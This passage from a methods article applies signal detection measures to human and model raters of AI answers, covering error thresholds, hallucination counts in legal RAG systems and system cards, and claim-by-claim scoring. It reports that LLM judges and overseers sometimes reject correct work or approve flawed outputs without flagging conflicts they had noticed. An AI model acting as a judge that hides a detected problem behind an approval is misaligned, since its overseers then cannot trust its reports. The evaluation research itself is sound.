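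Pooling also violates the assumption that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Under the strict rule, the incorrect curve is the sum of two bell curves, centred at 0.76 and 1.81, and is about 13% wider than the curve for sound answers. So d′ changes when the rater moves the cut-off, even if the rater's ability to spot errors stays the same. For example, if the rater becomes readier to reject and now rejects 30% of the sound answers, the curves imply that the same rater would reject 59% of the answers with minor errors and 90% of those with major ones. The strict d′ then falls from 1.28 to 1.19, while the tolerant d′ rises from 1.42 to 1.47. Both shifts are small compared with the sampling error in a set of 200.

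Rejecting more readily has a much larger effect on the number of mistakes. Under the strict rule, it cuts the rater's mistakes from 68 (60 misses and 8 false alarms) to about 54. Under the tolerant rule, it raises them from 44 to about 66. A supervisor would therefore tell this rater to reject more if using the strict labels, but not if using the tolerant ones.

The formula for the best cut-off agrees with the count of mistakes about whether the rater is too strict or too lenient. For someone who minds both kinds of mistake equally, the best c is the natural logarithm of the number of correct outputs divided by the number of incorrect ones, all divided by d′. Under the strict rule, this is ln(80/120)/1.28, or −0.32, so the rater's c of 0.64 is far too lenient. Under the tolerant rule, it is ln(140/60)/1.42, or 0.60, so the rater's c of 0.18 is too strict. Both ideal values are approximate,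 because the formula assumes equal normal curves and pooling breaks that assumption.

### Two models and the same raters

The damage is worse when a researcher compares two models, because their flawed answers may differ in severity. In another invented example, an older and a newer model each give 200 answers, of which 80 are sound and 120 are flawed. The older model's flawed answers include 30 with minor errors and 90 with a major error, while the newer model's include 90 with minor errors and 30 with a major error. For both models, raters reject 10% of sound answers, 30% of those with minor errors and 70% of those with a major error.

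| Rule | Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Older | 72/120 = 0.60 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Strict | Newer | 48/120 = 0.40 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Tolerant | Older | 63/90 = 0.70 | 17/110 = 0.15 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
| Tolerant | Newer | 21/30 = 0.70 | 35/170 = 0.21 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The raters rejected each kind of answer exactly as often on the newer model as before, but either rule would make it look as if the raters had changed. A researcher using the strict rule would report that they lost a third of their sensitivity and became more lenient, while one using the tolerant rule would report that they became slightly less sensitive and a little stricter.

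The pattern arises because minor errors affect a different rate under each rule. Under the strict rule they affect only the hit rate. If H falls while F stays the same, d′ falls by the full change in z(H) and c rises by half of it, so a loss of sensitivity always comes with an apparent lean towards approval. Under the tolerant rule minor errors affect only the false-alarm rate, and a rise in F lowers both d′ and c.

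Under the strict rule, changing only the mixture of errors lowers d′ by 0.51 and raises c by 0.25. These changes are close to the rough estimates for Wen and colleagues' programming raters, 0.48 and 0.24, so we can't tell from the estimates whether the raters or the mixture of wrong programs had changed.

The strict figures are correct. Raters approve more of the newer model's flawed answers, 72 out of 120 compared with 48 for the older model, and a company that needs error-free answers would want to know that. But it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the raters, because with these rejection rates the strict d′ can be anywhere from 0.76, if no flawed answer has a major error, to 1.81, if all of them do.

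Dropping the answers with minor errors would give both models the same results here: H = 0.70, F = 0.10, d′ = 1.81 and c = 0.38. But the newer model has only 30 answers with a major error, so the 95% interval for its d′ runs from about 1.2 to 2.4, and the comparison ignores 45% of its output. It also assumes that "major" means the same thing for both models. If the newer model's major errors are subtler, the mix of errors within that grade will again distort the comparison.

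Models seem to differ in the kinds of errors they make, though good evidence is scarce. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied 5,767 answers that six models had written from retrieved passages. The answers come from RAGTruth, where people marked every stretch of text that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. Shen scored how closely the sentences of each answer resembled the passages, expecting answers with errors to match less well. This was true of three Llama-2 models. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, answers with errors matched slightly better than clean ones, and Shen concludes that these models' errors tend to be fluent additions that stay close to the source. Human raters might well find such errors harder to spot. However, the score differences are tiny, and at GPT-4's overall error rate of 4.4%, only about six of its 146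 test answers would contain an error.

Shen used the strict rule and labelled an answer as hallucinated (containing invented or unsupported content) if it had even one marked stretch. By that rule, 29.6% of the answers were hallucinated, ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama-2 model. The annotators had sorted the marked stretches into evident and subtle ones, so Shen could have used a more tolerant rule that counted only the evident ones. Shen acknowledges that the single label discards the length, type and number of the errors.

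Researchers can fix the threshold before seeing any verdicts, so they aren't tempted to choose the one that gives the more striking comparison. It also helps to publish how many answers received each grade and how many of those the raters rejected. With three grades, that is six numbers per model, which readers can use to apply either threshold or to calculate a separate rejection rate for each grade.

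### Counting errors in legal answers

A tolerant rule can also count errors instead of judging how serious they are, and call an answer incorrect only if it has at least two. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides the counts needed to compare this rule with a strict one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. The study covers eight systems, which combine two search methods with four language models. One search method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and the other, E5, compares meanings.

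One set of 149 questions concerns the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. For each answer, Das and colleagues counted the claims that the reference evidence contradicted or did not support. They took the claim labels from their own benchmark and had no human raters approve or reject the answers. The data therefore show how the threshold changes the number of answers counted as incorrect, but not how it changes raters' d′.

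| System | Answers with one or more such claims | Answers with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 30 | 9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 30 | 15 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 30 | 3 |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 4 |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 17 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 46 | 14 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 54 | 22 |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 34 |

With BM25 as the search method, GPT-4 produced 46 incorrect answers (31%) by the strict rule and GPT-5 produced 30 (20%). GPT-5 looks better, although the gap is only about twice its standard error. If one bad claim is allowed, the counts are 14 and 15 and the advantage disappears, because GPT-4's flawed answers usually had a single bad claim (32 of the 46), while half of GPT-5's had more. The pattern is the same on the 168 French-language questions on civil law, where GPT-4 produced 26 incorrect answers and GPT-5 produced 14 by the strict rule, but each produced 3 when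 one bad claim is allowed.

Three systems tie at 30 incorrect answers under the strict rule, but they have 3, 9 and 15 answers with two or more bad claims. The threshold can also change which system ranks higher. BM25 with GPT-4 has two more incorrect answers than BM25 with the much smaller Llama model under the strict rule, but three fewer when one bad claim is allowed. Differences of two or three answers prove little about the systems, but a published ranking would still show them.

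These mixtures are enough to change a rater's d′. Suppose a reviewer rejected answers at the invented rates from before: 10% of those with no bad claim, 30% of those with one and 70% of those with more. With the real counts for the two BM25 systems, the reviewer's d′ under the strict rule would be 1.08 on GPT-4's answers and 1.28 on GPT-5's. Under the rule that allows one bad claim, it would be 1.57 and 1.69. The reviewer would appear to be better at judging GPT-5's answers under either rule, but the whole difference would come from how many errors each flawed answer contained.

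Counting errors is simple because nobody has to judge how serious each one is, but this means that minor and serious errors count the same. Das and colleagues discuss a question that asks how the GDPR requires organizations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, and many of the systems accepted the false assumption and built on it. Under a rule that allows one error, an answer whose only wrong claim is that the registry exists would count as correct, although it misinforms the reader about what they asked. An otherwise excellent answer with two misstated article numbers would count as incorrect. The count also depends on length, because a longer answer has more chances to include a second error. GPT-5's answers with BM25 averaged 17.9 claims, against 13.5 for GPT-4's.

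Das and colleagues use "strict" for a rate that counts only contradicted claims as hallucinations and ignores merely unsupported ones, which makes it more tolerant of the answers. The reported figures for this rate and the one that counts both kinds of claim do not fit two thresholds on the same scale. On the civil law questions, 8.3% of the answers from BM25 with GPT-5 had at least one contradicted or unsupported claim, while 16.6% had at least one contradicted claim. If both rates described the same claims, the second could not exceed the first.

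That problem also affects a result on 71 further GDPR questions written by a legal expert. With BM25, GPT-4 had fewer answers with any contradicted or unsupported claim than GPT-5 (18.3% against 22.5%) but more with a contradicted one (19.7% against 12.7%). Das and colleagues infer that GPT-5 is better at avoiding severe hallucinations. That may be right, but GPT-4's first rate is again lower than its second, which it can't be if the first includes every answer with a contradicted claim. The comparison therefore needs checking against the underlying claim labels. Das and colleagues list expert-reviewed labels as future work.

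### Wrong claims and major errors in OpenAI's system cards

Thresholds based on gravity appear in the system cards of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two measures of factual error on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. One is the share of claims that contain an error, minor or major. The other is the share of responses with at least one major error, which is the tolerant rule. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the figures:

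| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The improvement looks larger when measured by responses with a major error than by the share of claims that were wrong. Compared with o3, the model it replaced, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower share of wrong claims and 78% fewer responses with a major error. For gpt-5-main against GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. The two older models also rank differently on the two measures, since o3 had a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o but slightly more responses with a major error.

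The mixture of errors seems to have changed as well. If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, o3 made about 1.12 wrong claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 0.34. That is roughly 20 responses with a major error for every 100 wrong claims from o3, and 14 for every 100 from gpt-5-thinking. This is only a rough guide, because a response can contain several major errors, but the pattern is the same as in the invented comparison of an older and a newer model, where the newer model made fewer errors and a smaller share of them were serious. Raters could therefore miss more of the newer model's errors without having become worse at the job.

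These figures give only a range for the share of responses that the strict rule would call incorrect. For gpt-5-thinking, the share is at least 4.8%, because the strict rule counts every response with a major error as incorrect, and at most about 34%, because the share of responses with a wrong claim cannot exceed the average number of wrong claims per response. For o3, it could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. Treating 4.8% as the share of gpt-5-thinking responses with any mistake could understate that share by a factor of about seven.

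A language model with web access graded the responses and decided which errors were major. When people independently checked the claims it had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That check concerned whether claims were true. The response measure also depends on which errors count as major, but the card's section on hallucinations does not define "major" or report whether people would have classified the same errors that way.

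OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, reports both measures again, but only in charts. Aigazine, a news site, gives the values as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, against 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 therefore improved on GPT-5.1 by nearly half on claims and by about a third on responses. The December figures aren't comparable with those in the August card, where GPT-5 Thinking had 4.5% and 4.8%. By December, the same model's rate of wrong claims had fallen to a quarter, while its rate of responses with a major error had risen by half, so something in the prompts, the settings or the grading must have changed.

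When models write longer answers, the measured improvement can depend heavily on whether one counts claims or responses. In its card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, while its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

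Unlike the earlier evaluations, this one used a response measure that counted any factual error instead of only major ones, and its prompts came from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September (OpenAI, 2026), keep both changes and add a second measure, whether the new model repeats the error that the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The set is also limited for studying what people approve, because a conversation enters it only if a user noticed something wrong, or thought so, which leaves out errors that every user accepted. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, but the result can't be compared with GPT-5's 4.8%, which counted only major errors on prompts that nobody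 had flagged.

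## Errors noticed but tolerated, and rejections for the wrong reason

A threshold settles which outputs count as incorrect, but a verdict doesn't show what the rater noticed. Take the answer whose only fault is the wrong year for ibuprofen's launch. One rater approves it without noticing the error, while another knows the year is wrong but approves anyway because it makes no difference to someone with a headache. Under a strict threshold, both approvals are misses. The first rater needs more time or better sources, while the second only needs to be told that every error counts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly treats noticing a problem as a signal detection task and acting on it as a separate matter that depends on opportunity and resources.

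Rejections can mislead too. Suppose an answer denies that warfarin interacts with painkillers and also advises taking ibuprofen with food. A rater who wrongly believes that ibuprofen works only on an empty stomach rejects the answer for that advice. The rejection counts as a hit, although the rater objected to a sound sentence and missed the dangerous one.

### Crossing the verdict with what the rater found

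A researcher can separate these cases by asking the rater which errors they found and comparing the reply with the errors in the reference label. The table shows this comparison for the 120 flawed answers in the invented set of 200, under the strict threshold. The verdicts are the same as before, and the replies are also invented. "Found" means the rater named at least one real error.

| | Found an actual error | Did not find one | Total |
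|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 48 (right reason) | 12 (wrong reason) | 60 |
| Approved | 22 (tolerated) | 38 (unnoticed) | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 120 |

If only rejections for the right reason count, the hit rate falls from 60/120 = 0.50 to 48/120 = 0.40. Six of the 12 wrong-reason rejections were of answers with a major error, so the hit rate for major errors falls from 42/60 = 0.70 to 36/60 = 0.60. The 12 wrong-reason rejections are 10% of the flawed answers, and this rater also rejects 10% of sound answers. A rater who sometimes objects to correct passages will do so in flawed answers too, where the mistaken objection counts as a hit.

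The 60 misses include 22 errors that the rater saw and let pass, 20 of them minor. If every reported error counts as a detection, whatever the verdict, the rater detects something in 60 + 22 = 82 of the 120 flawed answers (0.68). If the rater reported nothing in the sound answers they approved, the false-alarm rate is still 0.10. Then d′ is 1.76 and c is 0.40, compared with 1.28 and 0.64 from the verdicts. So part of the apparent readiness to approve on weak evidence was tolerance of known flaws. Tolerance also made the rater look worse at detecting errors, because it lowered the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate.

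Under the tolerant threshold, the rater's 20 approvals of answers with known minor errors count as correct. But the rater also rejected 12 answers after finding a minor error, and those rejections count as false alarms. Neither threshold exactly matches the rater's own standard, because the rater tolerates some minor errors and rejects others.

The right-reason hit rate should be reported alongside d′, not used in its formula. Suppose a rater rejects half of all answers at random and happens to name a real error in a tenth of the flawed ones they reject. H and F are both 0.50, so d′ is 0, as it should be for guessing. Replacing H with the right-reason rate of 0.05 would give a d′ of about −1.6, as if the rater could tell the answers apart but deliberately gave the wrong verdict. In the d′ formula, a hit requires only an impression beyond the cut-off, but a right-reason hit also requires finding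 the error. Radiologists use separate methods for localisation scoring, which credits a reader only for marking the right place on an image.

### How often a rejection names the real error

d′ already allows for indiscriminate rejection, but not for a rater who relies on some clue that happens to go with errors, such as clumsy writing. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test that exposes such clues. Models had to judge answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 citations of replaced standards, about as high a share as the leading models. It also objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited the same standards as of a date before the replacement existed, when they were still valid. It was objecting to old documents without comparing the dates.

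In the same pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the citation, not the text of either document. It objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main experiment, where Gemini could read both documents' titles and abstracts, it objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 46% if every objection counts, or 0% if only objections that the standard is out of date count.

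*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions in which experts marked the errors. For 191 graduate-level science questions, the experts approved or edited flawed solutions meant to fool non-specialists. OpenAI's o3-mini called 95.8% of these flawed but identified the first error the experts had marked in only 61.8%. It also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. Together, these rates give a signal-detection criterion (c) of about −0.8, which indicates a bias toward rejection, so some of its correct rejections probably came from that bias.

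People show a similar gap. Programmers in the same study who read arguments about whether a piece of code worked rejected 91.6% of those that reached the wrong conclusion, but their explanation matched the reference in only 59.6% of cases. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this may be because evaluators find it hard to describe an error consistently, and their results on science questions support this. Even a model that saw the correct solution beside the flawed one agreed with the experts about the first error only 73.8% of the time, so 73.8% is a fairer comparison for o3-mini's 61.8% than 100%.

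### Five model overseers

Interpreting Chen and colleagues' study of five model overseers required counting how often an overseer rejected a flawed recommendation for the right reason. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The overseer read the candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or violated exactly one. Chen and colleagues varied how much detail the assistant gave about its checks and whether each review included the restaurant's name. They ran every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

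The overseers rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the flawed recommendations at each of the four levels of detail. These rates alone don't show that the overseers found the errors, because they also rejected a lot of correct work. When the reviews had no names, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account of the assistant's checks to 60% with the most detailed one, as part of the shift in c towards rejection. But the overseers had found the errors, since they named the violated requirement in 98.1% of the hits overall and in at least 97.5% at every level.

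Chen and colleagues also had two models classify the overseers' reasons for rejecting correct recommendations, and two people checked a sample. When the reviews had no names, about 60% of these false alarms cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and, at the most detailed level, cut the false-alarm rate of the most suspicious model from 96% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it. Part of the bias towards rejection measured by c was thus due to a flaw in how the researchers displayed the evidence.

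The judges were all models, each flawed recommendation had a single error, and the review that exposed it was always on screen. Naming one of a few listed requirements is also much easier than finding a false step in a proof, so 98% is too much to expect for long answers. People may also react differently from models. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models with human raters on a collection of hate speech, and the models differed systematically in how severe they were.

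### Approvals that conceal a noticed problem

A rating form can hide what raters noticed. In their main experiment, Shah and colleagues gave the judges a record of which standards had been replaced, but deleted half of its entries. As a result, the record listed the old standard as still in force for 24 outdated citations. Gemini had caught 23 of these from the documents alone, but with the faulty record it caught one and passed the other 23 without comment.

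Shah and colleagues then added a reason that judges could choose when the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 citations, so many of its earlier approvals had hidden a conflict that it could report when given the option. GPT-5.5 chose it twice, Gemma 4 26B three times and Claude Opus 4.5 never, so their failure to report the conflicts remains unexplained. People who can only click "approve" or "reject" can't report such doubts either.

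A follow-up question can also make a rater notice an error they had missed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had models decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four models wrongly picked a side between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked them in a fresh session whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of the models classified it as two-sided for about two thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side, compared with under 12% of those where they had been right to pick one. These two models could detect the conflict when asked about it, but they may not have noticed it when they gave the verdict. A human rater's answer to a follow-up question leaves the same doubt.

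Instructions affect what judges report even when their decisions stay the same. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models played judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. They named and corrected it in 9% of rulings with an ordinary prompt and in 25% with a prompt that stated their duty to do so, but the prompt did not change how often they adopted it. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the judges had overlooked all of the other 91% of errors under the ordinary prompt.

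### Different standards for "good enough"

People disagree about how much error is acceptable, even within one profession. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. One person's standard can also change. The evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues accepted more wrong answers in later rounds, but the tasks and rating forms had also changed, which may explain part of the increase.

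Researchers can estimate these differences without a reference label. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for raters who scored summaries from 1 to 5, using a Rasch model, a method from educational testing:

log [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect in question, and τₖ the difficulty of moving from score k to the next one up. If a typical rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 4 only 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores. The model can adjust scores for raters who are consistently harsh or lenient. But low severity, like a high c, can mean either that the rater missed errors or that the rater forgave them.

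Telling raters what to expect can change how often they reject answers. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians assess a model's answers to 319 difficult medical questions. For the last 170, the clinicians knew that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who assessed every question, then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%. That clinician's own answers also matched the official ones more often (57.6% against 45.6%), so the warning may have led to better checking as well as more suspicion. A pool of nine other clinicians, who split the same questions, barely changed (54.1% against 53.7%). Because the warning came at a fixed point in the list, a difference between the earlier and later questions could also explain the first clinician's change.

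Pay can move the cut-off without affecting raters' ability to spot errors. Suppose a rater earns $1 for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The rater does best by rejecting any answer that is more likely wrong than right. If approving a wrong answer also costs the rater $2, the rater does best by rejecting whenever the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds one in four. Psychologists have long used such payments to shift people's cut-offs in detection experiments, although people usually shift them less than would maximize their earnings.

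Effort works in a similar way. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares three payment schemes for people who classify distorted images under a time limit, with an AI's suggestion on screen. They can accept the suggestion with one choice, but if they reject it, they have to pick from 16 categories on a second screen. Someone paid only per image finished would have a reason to accept suggestions they doubted. A bonus for correct verdicts, like the one Wen and colleagues paid, gives raters a reason to act on their doubts.

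### Stating the threshold and asking what the rater found

Raters can apply the researcher's threshold only if the instructions state it. If the instructions just ask "Is this answer correct?", each rater has to decide whether a wrong launch year matters. Researchers can settle this by writing either "Reject the answer if it contains any false statement, however unimportant" or "Reject the answer only if an error could harm the reader or leave them with the wrong answer to their question". Under the sample instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a wrong name or date in a solution counts as an error, but a miscalculation counts only if it affects later reasoning.

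Another option is to collect both strict and loose verdicts. In *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), three raters judged 440 model outputs using a written codebook that defined strict and loose judgments and specified which error takes precedence when an output has several. A rater who fails an output strictly but passes it loosely has noticed the flaw and tolerates it.

Instructions can also rule out rejections for the wrong reason. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), experts identified an error in a model's answer to each question. An evaluator then checked other models' answers and could reject one only if it contained exactly that error. If the evaluator follows this rule, every rejection has the right reason, but an approved answer may contain any number of other errors. The approval rate therefore can't be used as the rate of correct answers.

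In other studies, the researcher needs the follow-up question. Raters should answer it after approvals as well as rejections, since tolerated errors occur only in answers that raters approve. If only rejections led to extra writing, raters would also soon learn that approving is quicker. The question should invite them to list errors they thought too small to matter and to quote the passage, so that someone who doesn't know the verdict can match it to the reference errors. Raters should submit their verdict before they see the question, so that they can't change it afterwards. Once they expect the question they may read more carefully, so it's worth comparing their verdicts with those of a second group that isn't asked it.

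Even a careful reply is incomplete when an output has many errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers reported between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Some may have noticed others without listing them, since two serious faults are enough to reject a paper. A reviewer who reported three had good reason to reject the paper but left out two thirds of its major errors. In a table that only records whether the rater found an actual error, this reviewer would look the same as one who found all nine.

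## Scoring each claim separately

To distinguish a reviewer who reported three errors from one who reported nine, a researcher has to score each claim separately. A claim is the smallest part of an output that someone can check as true or false on its own. The hit rate becomes the share of false claims that the rater marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate becomes the share of true claims that the rater marks as wrong. A partly correct answer no longer needs a threshold, because its false and true claims go into separate rows of the table of outcomes. The researcher instead has to decide how finely to split the answer and which claim each mark refers to, and both decisions change d′.

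### Counting marks

The researcher first splits each output into claims and labels each one true or false. The rater reads the output without seeing the labels and marks whatever looks wrong. The researcher then matches each mark to a claim and counts the outcomes. This is how the count might go for a short invented answer about ibuprofen:

| Claim | Reference label | Rater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
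| Ibuprofen relieves headaches. | True | No mark | Correctly left alone |
| It first went on sale in 1995. | False | No mark | Miss |
| It does not interact with warfarin. | False | Marked | Hit |
| It can irritate the stomach. | True | Marked | False alarm |

Four claims reveal very little about a rater, so the researcher pools the claims from many outputs before calculating H and F.

Suppose each answer in the invented set of 200 contains 10 claims. The 80 sound answers have no false claims, the 60 with only minor errors have one each, and the 60 with a major error have three each, which makes 240 false claims and 1,760 true ones. In the invented replies, the rater found a real error in 32 of the answers with minor errors and 38 of those with a major error. If the rater marked the single false claim in each of the 32 and two of the three in each of the 38, H is 108/240 = 0.45. The rater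 also rejected 12 flawed answers and 8 sound ones without finding a real error. If the rater marked one true claim in each of these 20, F is 20/1,760, or about 0.011.

These rates give a d′ of 2.15 and a c of 1.20. The d′ is higher than all three values for whole answers (1.28, 1.42 and 1.81), but the rater hasn't improved. Separating false claims from true ones is a different task from separating flawed answers from sound ones, so the d′ values are on different scales. For a rater who minds both kinds of mistake equally, a c of 1.20 is only a little too lenient. True claims outnumber false ones by more than seven to one, so the best c would be about 0.93.

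### Why a verdict on the answer says little about its claims

Many studies record one verdict per output, not one per claim. A researcher who also has claim labels might treat a rejection as a rejection of every claim in the answer. The table shows the effect of doing this with the 68 answers that the invented rater rejected.

| Kind of answer | Rejected | False claims in rejected answers | True claims in rejected answers |
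|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Minor errors only | 18 | 18 | 162 |
| Major error | 42 | 126 | 294 |
| All | 68 | 144 | 536 |

H is 144/240 = 0.60 and F is 536/1,760 = 0.30, which gives a d′ of 0.76 and a c of 0.13. The same rater's d′ was 2.15 when calculated from claim marks. The difference comes mostly from the last column. A rater who rejects an answer for one false claim has not objected to the other nine, but the first calculation counts all nine as false alarms.

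Even a rater who rejected all 120 flawed answers and approved all 80 sound ones, which is correct under the strict threshold, would have an F of 960/1,760 = 0.55. Approvals cause the opposite problem. The rater in the example approved 20 answers after noticing a minor error in each, and spreading those approvals over the claims counts the 20 noticed errors as misses.

The method is valid only if each output contains a single claim. Otherwise the researcher must either collect a mark for each claim or analyze only whole outputs. The marks can be combined into a verdict, but only with a rule for doing so.

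### Splitting text into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern for claim-by-claim scoring of language models in *FActScore* (2023). They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and checked them against Wikipedia. They called the units "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The score of a response y is

f(y) = supported atomic facts in y ÷ all atomic facts in y

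A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its responses, excluding those in which it declined to answer. InstructGPT first split each biography into facts, one group of freelancers revised the split, and a second group labelled each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Two freelancers labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

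The score measures the systems, not the people who read their biographies, but a researcher needs the same split and labels to calculate H and F. Min and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that Wikipedia does not contradict itself. The first assumption suits a birth date better than medical advice. *MedScore* (2025) applies the approach to medical answers, and its scores changed greatly with the method of checking claims.

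Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested how much the choice of split affects the score. They ran seven set-ups on the same 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5. The lowest average FActScore, 24.1%, came from a grammar parser that produced claims the text had not made, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six set-ups averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%. The coarsest and finest splits both averaged 33.0%, so doubling the number of claims barely changed the average share that was supported. The difference could be larger for a single model. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with the finest split and 56.1% with another.

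Splitting sentences into claims caused some of the errors in these scores. When Wanner and colleagues removed claims that the original sentence did not support, the average score for the standard FActScore set-up rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. They also noticed that this set-up often repeats a claim with one more detail added. For example, it might produce "Nash earned a degree", "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" and "Nash earned a degree in mathematics in 1948". If Nash never earned a degree, that one mistake becomes three false claims, and a rater who overlooked it would have three misses.

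Larger differences appear when the splitter also decides which sentences contain anything to check. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o each time:

| Method | Claims | Sentences with at least one claim | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
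| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40.4% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58.3% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 96.5% | 89.1% |

One method therefore extracts about 19 claims from an average answer, and another extracts about 73. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences, and Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson designed, came closest to that figure. VeriScore captured only 56% of the checkable pieces of information, so an error that a rater marked in the rest would have no matching claim. SAFE and DnD extracted claims from almost everything, including opinions and advice, which a researcher can't sensibly label true or false.

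Claims also need enough context to keep their meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest supports government regulations. If a splitter drops the context of electric vehicles, a checker who finds that the guest opposes regulations in health care would label a true sentence false.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags contains one claim about each state, but also the claims that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. They left atomicity, the degree to which each claim contains only one piece of information, out of their evaluation. Recent splitting prompts still differ on where to stop. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) keeps a list together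 if the same statement applies to every item. The one in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) splits a conjunction whenever its parts could have different labels. "Warfarin interacts with ibuprofen and aspirin" is one claim under the first rule and two under the second.

The second rule is better for measuring raters because every claim needs a single label, and a half-true claim brings back the threshold problem on a smaller scale. But the researcher should split the text before checking it, or false sentences will tend to be split more carefully than true ones. Conditional statements should stay whole. The annotator guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) count "If X, Y" as one claim, and separating "you take warfarin" from "ibuprofen is risky" would change the advice. In an argument, the link between two steps needs its own claim, such as "step 3 follows from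 step 2", since both steps can be true even when the inference is bad.

Newer systems still differ in how many claims they extract from a text. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, three extractors returned 739, 923 and 2,464 claims. The extractor that returned the most found 76% of the claims on a reference list, and the one that returned the fewest found 54%, with nearly the same precision. Careful splitting can still work well for a particular purpose. For *VetScore* (2026), which scores answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 split passages and found problems in 11. Correcting the problems changed those 11 scores by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006.

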